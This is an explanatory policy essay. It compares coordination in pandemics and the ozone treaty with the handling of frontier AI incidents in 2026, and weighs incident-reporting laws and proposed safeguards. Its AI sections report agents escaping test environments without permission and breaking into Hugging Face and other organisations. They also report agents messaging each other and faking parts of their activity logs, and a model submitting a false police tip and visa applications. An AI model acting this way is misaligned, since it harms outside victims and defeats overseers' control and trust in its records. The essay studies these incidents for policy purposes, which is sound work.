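In a pandemic, too, early warning can harm whoever gives it. The International Health Regulations, a treaty among 196 countries, require a government to assess whether an unusual outbreak (1) has a serious effect on public health, (2) is unexpected, (3) carries a significant risk of spreading abroad, and (4) carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. WHO can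 also ask a government about an outbreak that WHO has learned of from other sources, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, from a notice on the local health commission's website. They asked China for confirmation on 1 January and received it on 3 January, when China reported 44 cases. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus within days, but the sequence became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day for "rectification".

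Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing from person to person. If cases were doubling every five days, they multiplied sixteenfold between the first notice and that confirmation. WHO's emergency committee, divided over the evidence, did not recommend declaring an international emergency until 30 January. Many governments did little during February despite the warning. Faster reporting would have brought the warning forward, but it could not have made governments act on it.

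WHO could not send inspectors into Wuhan without China's consent, and the International Health Regulations contain no penalty for reporting an outbreak late. They also do little to protect countries that report promptly. In November 2021, South African scientists announced a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The bans gave other governments a reason not to report outbreaks. Early detection is partly a weakest-link problem, because a disease can spread if a single government fails to report it. Amendments to the regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but no penalties.

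Wernli and colleagues argue that relying on each country's ability to react and recover is unsustainable, because systemic crises do too much damage. They note that the triggers in 2008 and 2020 were local and that vulnerabilities had been building up for years. Finance was thinly regulated and had contracts that nobody could trace. The pandemic struck populations with no immunity, many elderly or unhealthy people and unprepared health services. They recommend first reducing such vulnerabilities, and second intervening before a local event gets out of control. Two cases cannot establish that reducing vulnerabilities should come first, though, and early intervention still depends on a government being willing to report bad news against its own interests.

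### COVAX and the two billion doses

Scientists and firms developed several effective COVID-19 vaccines within a year, as can happen when protection depends on the most successful effort. Sharing the vaccines fairly proved harder. COVAX, set up in 2020 by WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, was meant to buy vaccines for many countries at once, with UNICEF handling much of the delivery. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million.

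COVAX had to raise money before it could sign contracts, and by then rich governments had reserved most of the early production. Its main supplier was the Serum Institute of India, and India kept the doses at home when infections surged there in spring 2021. By the end of that year, people around the world had received more than nine billion doses, of which COVAX had supplied only about a tenth. World production was large enough to meet COVAX's target several times over, but COVAX owned no factories and could not outbid or overrule the governments that had them.

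COVAX ran two years late, but it had delivered nearly two billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023. Gavi estimates that these doses prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. This estimate deserves some caution because Gavi helped organise COVAX, but even late and partial deliveries protected the people who received them. Efforts to limit damage typically bring some benefit even when they are late or incomplete.

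### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly in response to these failures. They left the hardest part, a system for sharing pathogens and the products made using them, to an annex. Under the agreement's outline, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO and donate at least half of that.

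Under the system, countries where new diseases are likely to appear would provide early information in return for a claim on vaccines made elsewhere. If it worked, it would give governments a reason to share information and would reserve some vaccine supply for a body like COVAX before the next emergency.

According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogens' genetic sequences. Developing countries object that they would be sharing data with no guarantee of receiving vaccines in return. If nobody knows which company downloaded a sequence, nobody can make that company share the resulting vaccines. However, paperwork that delays researchers also delays vaccines, which supports the rich countries' position.

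Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that by September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to include, which laboratories and databases could take part, and what countries must do when they detect a pathogen. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. In November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), member states reaffirmed their aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, more than seven years after the outbreak in Wuhan. Sixty countries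 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

### Why governments could agree to phase out CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 addressed an easier problem. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers. Once American regulation looked likely, DuPont also stood to benefit if its foreign competitors faced the same limits.

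The United States also had reason to act alone. Government economists estimated in 1987 that, even if no other country joined, the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The largest contributor to a danger can rarely expect a return of more than sixty to one from reducing it.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had firmly established the cause of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which British scientists had reported in 1985. Mostafa Tolba, the UN environment chief who helped to negotiate the protocol, described it as a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. The first version only required the parties to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed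 to end it altogether. Binding schedules gave companies the confidence to invest in substitutes. Scientific panels have kept governments working from the same facts through a series of assessments, the latest of which is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, so staying out became more expensive as membership grew. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or import refrigerators containing CFCs from them. Suppose a country saves 5 units by staying out but loses 0.1 units in trade for each member. It would stay out if there were 20 members, because it would lose only 2 units, but it would join if there were 100, because it would lose 10. Once there are more than 50 members, every such country gains by joining. The protocol now has 198 parties, according to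 allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*.

Developing countries had more time to comply, and from 1991 a Multilateral Fund helped them pay for the change. Parties that fell behind usually got help along with pressure. When Russia admitted in the mid-1990s that it could not stop production on time, the other parties restricted its exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories. The factories stopped making CFCs by the end of 2000.

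The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone hole has responded more slowly and varies from year to year with the weather. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. A strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the largest in a decade, but scientists quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. According to The New Indian Express, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

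### How scientists caught the CFC-11 makers

Parties to the protocol report their production and trade every year and license imports and exports, as IANS's *India highlights commitment to Montreal protocol at OEWG48* (2026) describes. Gas from a secret factory missing from these reports can still be detected in the air.

CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam, and reported production had ended by 2010. After that, only old foam and equipment should have released it, in smaller amounts each year. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) explains how scientists detected a rise in emissions. Two networks of remote stations measure the gas worldwide. Its concentration fell by 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018. The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew,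 which pointed to a source in the north. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes.

To find out where the gas came from, scientists studied polluted air that reached monitoring stations downwind of industrial regions, including one on the South Korean island of Jeju. They traced 60 per cent of the increase, plus or minus 40 percentage points, to eastern China, where several lines of evidence pointed to new production. Few other regions have stations in the right places, so the source of the rest remains uncertain.

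In 2018 the scientists reported the global increase in CFC-11 emissions, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted to using the gas in foam. China's government inspected foam makers nationwide and closed illegal production sites. In 2019 global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, back to the level of 2008 to 2012, and about 60 per cent of the fall was in eastern China. The other parties had imposed no trade penalty. Public exposure and Chinese enforcement probably stopped the production, though the timing alone cannot prove it. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) interprets a lasting fall in a related gas as further evidence that the phase-out in China has succeeded.

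Five years passed between the first rise in emissions and the public report. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra gas will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. The harm was modest because CFCs do damage by building up slowly, and a violator can add only a little each year. An escaped pathogen would have spread around the world many times in five years. The ozone case therefore shows that coordination can prevent harm that accumulates, but it is poor evidence about failures that spread quickly.

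### Gaps in the ozone treaty

Lawful emissions may delay recovery more than the illegal production did. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up to make other products, because the negotiators expected only 0.5 per cent to leak and production to decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimate that 3.6 per cent typically leaks and find that production has risen. Continued leakage at that rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, even if every country complied fully with the protocol.

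In 2016 the parties extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Reported emissions of one HFC, HFC-23, still do not match atmospheric measurements. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on new monitoring stations in the poorly covered global South, or on new measures against illegal trade. Violations in a country far from any station would be harder to detect than China's were.

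Funding has also fallen. The parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. The previous three-year round was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The new sum is at most 57 per cent of that estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate.

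### Answers to the five questions

The answers for finance describe the crisis of 2008, and those for pandemics describe COVID-19.

| Question | Finance | Pandemics | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many actors had to cooperate? | A few dozen supervisors and central banks, overseeing thousands of firms | 196 governments and a small number of vaccine makers | Fewer than two dozen CFC producers; 24 countries and the European Community at first, 198 parties now |
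| Did they agree on the threat? | They underrated it until banks began to fail | Not in the first weeks, and many governments waited even after the alarm | Enough to begin limited cuts, then increasingly |
| Who held the means to act? | Central banks and finance ministries | National governments and manufacturers; WHO and COVAX held little | The producers, who had substitutes, with a fund to help poorer countries |
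| Could anyone check compliance? | National supervisors could, but only for part of each international group | WHO could ask questions but could not inspect without consent | Yes, through yearly reports and measurements of the air, with gaps in coverage |
| What happened to those who did not comply? | National penalties for firms; for countries, little beyond criticism | No penalty, while countries that reported promptly faced travel bans | Trade limits for countries outside the treaty; pressure, help and publicity for members |
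| Which stage of control does the evidence concern? | Mostly stopping the spread | Stopping the spread and limiting the damage | Preventing the harm from building up |

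## Coordination over advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

About as few companies build the most capable AI models as once made CFCs, so bringing them together should be easy. Checking on them is harder, because anyone with a monitoring station can sample the air for CFCs, while the record of what an AI model has done is mostly on its developer's own computers. During 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of tests at several of these companies and into other organisations' computers. The agents did little lasting damage, so these incidents were near misses, but the incidents provide some of the first real evidence of how companies and governments coordinate when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes.

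### Who holds the models, the law and the skill

The developers hold the models, the computers that run them and the logs of what the models did, so a legislator can ask about a model's behavior in public but cannot look up the answer. In August, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about several incidents and requested the logs. In September he complained that the company had not released them. It had also not answered his question about how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment.

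Governments hold the legal power, though unevenly. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, while the European Union has the AI Act. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office can demand documents, test models, require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw a model, although it prefers to begin with technical conversations. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The unit that uses them had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

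Outside evaluators have some of the necessary expertise. They include METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. These evaluators can read a model's record of its own actions and tell a harmless oddity from a dangerous one, but they see only what a developer lets them see. The American government was in much the same position during the Deepwater Horizon spill, when it needed BP's underwater vehicles to see the leak.

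### Who noticed the breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. Agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier warnings at the company. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, repaired what they found and let the tests resume. The leaders handling that incident either did not know about the messages or did not understand what they meant.

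The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11 July, and the company's own monitoring caught them within days. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had fixed the vulnerabilities, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attacker's 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff switched to a model that anyone can download and run.

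OpenAI found out partly by accident that it was the source of the attack on Hugging Face. The programmer Willison (2026) reconstructed the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents' activity in their own network. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them, and realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. By then, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity.

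The two companies cooperated well once they had made the connection. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work. But Hugging Face had stopped the spread without OpenAI's help, using its own staff and equipment. The most damaging failure was inside OpenAI, where one team saw the warning signs about six weeks before the attack, but the people who later needed that information did not have it. A better agreement with other companies would not have solved this, because OpenAI already has authority over all its employees.

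Hugging Face is also an unusually capable victim. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and found within a day that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. It notified all three on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

### Who investigated

Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated the breach with outside security firms, and OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to study why the agents had behaved as they did. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to METR (2026), they focused on 7 to 13 July, and the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July and reports that the researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response.

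Their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This disclosed much more than the law required and told other developers a good deal about the agents. But the terms excluded the questions that matter most for coordination, such as what happened to the warning in late May. OpenAI says it is reviewing this itself.

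Outside investigators may help even before they reach any conclusions. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its tests in July, but SecurityWeek reports that the scan missed a batch. The company found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, which was also investigating its incidents, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. It might have found the batch anyway, but having to hand over complete records gives people a reason to check that none are missing.

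METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study the training data. It has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

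### Why the law did not require a report

California has the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four kinds of incident:

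- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophe does harm. The law has in mind more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

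Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, which rules out the first three. The fourth is debatable. According to Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also points to the exception for safety tests. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, but their definition is essentially the same, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

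A rule based on deaths and damage will miss most near misses. Defenders of the narrow definition can answer that an office swamped with reports of minor software faults would overlook the serious ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI itself has asked the state to widen the definition to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face breach, but apparently not an escape that a developer caught before it reached anyone else, such as the one OpenAI's staff saw in May.

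OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Fischer and Presta doubt that the legal definition covers the breach, which caused no death, injury, damage to critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches in the definition, but it is not binding.

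Notification also required little of OpenAI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, points out that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers, so rival companies may not learn which precaution failed. The notice did prompt further inquiry, as the AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI has since filed another report, about a dormant German wiki that its agents took over in the spring. The Commission would not say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

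Kara recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and show that they had fixed the fault. Independent investigators would examine the worst cases. Kara also suggests testing a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules to a NASA-run system within ten days usually avoids a penalty. But the pilot's mistake has typically hurt nobody, while protecting a company whose agent had broken into a hospital would disadvantage the hospital.

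### From event to notice in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It had been making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic said the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The police website flagged the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

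According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the AI model submitted it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and met them the next day. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Most reporting laws count their deadlines from discovery. If California's law had covered the false tip, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline with six days to spare. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would have required it to notify the authorities six days sooner, cutting the total delay from 81 days to 75. No notice deadline could have shortened the 72 days before discovery. Only closer monitoring by Anthropic could have done that, because the police had no reason to look in their spam folder for evidence of an AI accident. If the harm had doubled every week, it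 would have grown more than a thousandfold before anyone knew.

In other cases, the company took longer to tell the victims. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, then waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. The notice came 84 days after the breach, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at a security company. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Companies understandably hesitate to share early findings, which are often wrong, but a victim can use even a rough warning to check its own systems.

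### Washington's response

In late September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House promising four layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". In early October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. (The administration calls AI "super intelligence".) The force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

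On 16 October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attacks. Their document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

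This definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this excludes any action the operator or an attacker directed. If a hacker hides an order in a web page and an agent obeys, the event is an ordinary security problem. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had told the agents to hack inside the test, but nobody had told them to leave the test.

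An event can count as a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI's staff probably saw one in late May, when agents reached the internet without permission. If they had recognised it and reported it that week, NIST and the NSA would have learned of it about six weeks before Hugging Face did. California's law would not have required them to report it, even if they had recognised it.

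But the practices are voluntary. NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to preserve evidence, plan how to shut agents down, use outside auditors, and resume work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should also meet their existing legal duties, share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. The agencies' "voluntarily" is hard to reconcile with the Super Intelligence Force's "must", and Michael's process will have to settle which applies.

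The document is written mainly for companies that train and test agents, so it offers little to a police department or hospital that an agent has reached. According to a count in TechRadar, four developers disclosed some 30 incidents between July and October. Roughly half affected an outside party, and none of those parties was building such agents. Hoefer notes that other developers need candid reports of what engineers knew, and when, to prevent the next incident, but prosecutors and plaintiffs need the same information to win a case. Companies may therefore write their reports with their lawyers in mind.

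NIST next plans to update its general guidance on responding to computer incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop of more than 400 people, some of whom warned that failures involving AI agents may unfold faster than human responders can react. In Perrow's terms, such systems may be too tightly coupled for a reporting rule to stop a failure from spreading. If so, reports would mainly help prevent later failures from starting.

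### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The October practices apply only to companies that choose to follow American guidance, and several of the strongest AI developers are Chinese. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written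 statement from the talks.

The announcement did not settle which events each side should report through the channel or how soon, who would answer, or whether a company's failed test would count as well as an accident in a weapons laboratory. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was much more specific. Each side undertook to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides knew what a detonation was, and each had a strong interest in hearing about one because it might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack.

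Governments have a weaker interest in reporting AI incidents to each other. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese banks, a quick call could prevent the Chinese government from treating it as an act of war, so Washington would probably want to make one. But if the model escaped and did no damage abroad, reporting it would reveal to a rival how capable the model was and how poorly its developer had guarded it. The channel is therefore more promising for limiting the damage from an incident that has crossed the border than for warning of one that has not. Even then, the other government may decline the call, as China did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary asked to speak with its defence minister after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

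### Companies that hold back

Companies can also slow down before an incident. After the July breaches, OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs and locked away the model most responsible. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training, outside firms' testing of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. These steps all followed incidents, and promises to pause in advance have held up less well. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, as finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models approached certain dangers.

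On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will try waiting 14 days before using each new model in research on making AI more capable.

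Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published in December, that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. The ratio is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work both continue during the delay. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms have contributed more than larger training runs to recent gains, and researchers can keep looking for better algorithms while the big computers do other work.

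Amodei's stated aim was better security, and six weeks of security work could be worth much more than delaying the danger by two or three days. How much more depends on what Anthropic's staff do with the time, which outsiders cannot easily check. The estimate still shows how little one company can slow the whole field. If five equal companies each had a similar effect and all five paused, simple addition would give a delay of 10 to 15 days. The true figure would probably be higher, since no rival would be left to carry on, but it could still be well short of six weeks if research continued.

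### A shared limit, and what rivals may agree

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

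The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a shared limit would set a minimum that no company's model could go below without permission.

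Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic. He gave Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Two models could both have a perplexity of 4 even if only one had practised hacking for months. The July breach gives this objection some support, because OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had rewarded the model behind the breach for probing its surroundings.

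Uncertain thresholds ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, but a known limit may not be enough to make AI companies cooperate. The students who fell short of a known threshold lost their money automatically. A company that crosses an agreed limit faces no automatic penalty and may gain customers. Its rivals would have to detect the breach, which requires a common test on text that no company has trained on, and then respond to it.

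Competition law restricts how AI developers can coordinate. In the United States, courts generally treat a bare agreement among competitors to produce less as illegal, whatever its purpose, and safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding as a protection against cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors may not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. European law can exempt an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. A pact to delay new models would carry real legal risk in both places, though a court might examine it more patiently than a price cartel.

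Rivals can share warnings with much less antitrust risk. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement signed by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise safety, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute could not tell how the companies were using it.

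Each company may also set a limit for itself and hope that others follow, as long as they have not agreed to do so. A government can make joint action lawful. The Defense Production Act lets American officials sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. FEMA used it in 2020 so that suppliers of masks and other medical goods could plan together. An administration that wanted a shared limit on AI could probably use the same law.

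### What 24 countries have in place

The American and European rules are better developed than most. In November, the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI. Researchers led from Renmin University in Beijing and the University of Cambridge scored public documents on 22 indicators. Most countries did relatively well on institutions, such as having a responsible ministry, and worse on testing models, checking compliance and holding anyone accountable.

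Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of deployment controls and arrangements for open-source models. The report also found particular gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents, and cross-border information exchange and exercises.

The researchers chose the 24 countries for their own analysis and warn against reading the scores as a ranking. The survey relies on public documents, so it would miss confidential arrangements, and its data stop at 31 August, before the American practices. A more serious limitation is that the indicators record whether an arrangement exists, not whether it works. A country with a law like California's could score well and still receive no report of a breach like Hugging Face's. The true gap is therefore probably wider than the scores suggest,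 and the survey may overrate the countries with the most written arrangements.

### The coordination gap

Much of what went wrong in July fits an argument in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). The leading developers publish safety policies that specify which tests a model must pass and when the company will withhold it. Mengesha argues that these policies focus on prevention and include little on how the company would work with others if prevention failed. In a crisis, the companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would be having their most important conversations for the first time.

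Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Each company that prepares for a joint response spends money and limits its own freedom to act, while the benefits go to everybody. A company that spells out what it would do in a crisis also gives up some bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

Other dangerous fields have created ways to coordinate. Nuclear regulators share a scale for rating accidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue over terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations set a deadline for reporting outbreaks. In the United States, each critical industry has a designated agency that regularly brings its owners and operators together. Mengesha sees the same functions in all of these: an advance commitment to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and a standing place to meet.

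AI lacks some of the conditions that helped these arrangements grow. Outbreaks and reactor accidents are fairly easy to recognise, while harm from AI may look like a software fault, a crime or a mental-health problem. Nuclear and health officials had decades to learn from accidents, but Mengesha thinks AI failures may be too severe and happen too fast for learning by doing.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and run exercises. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation,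 access to public computing or government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to carry out its plan.

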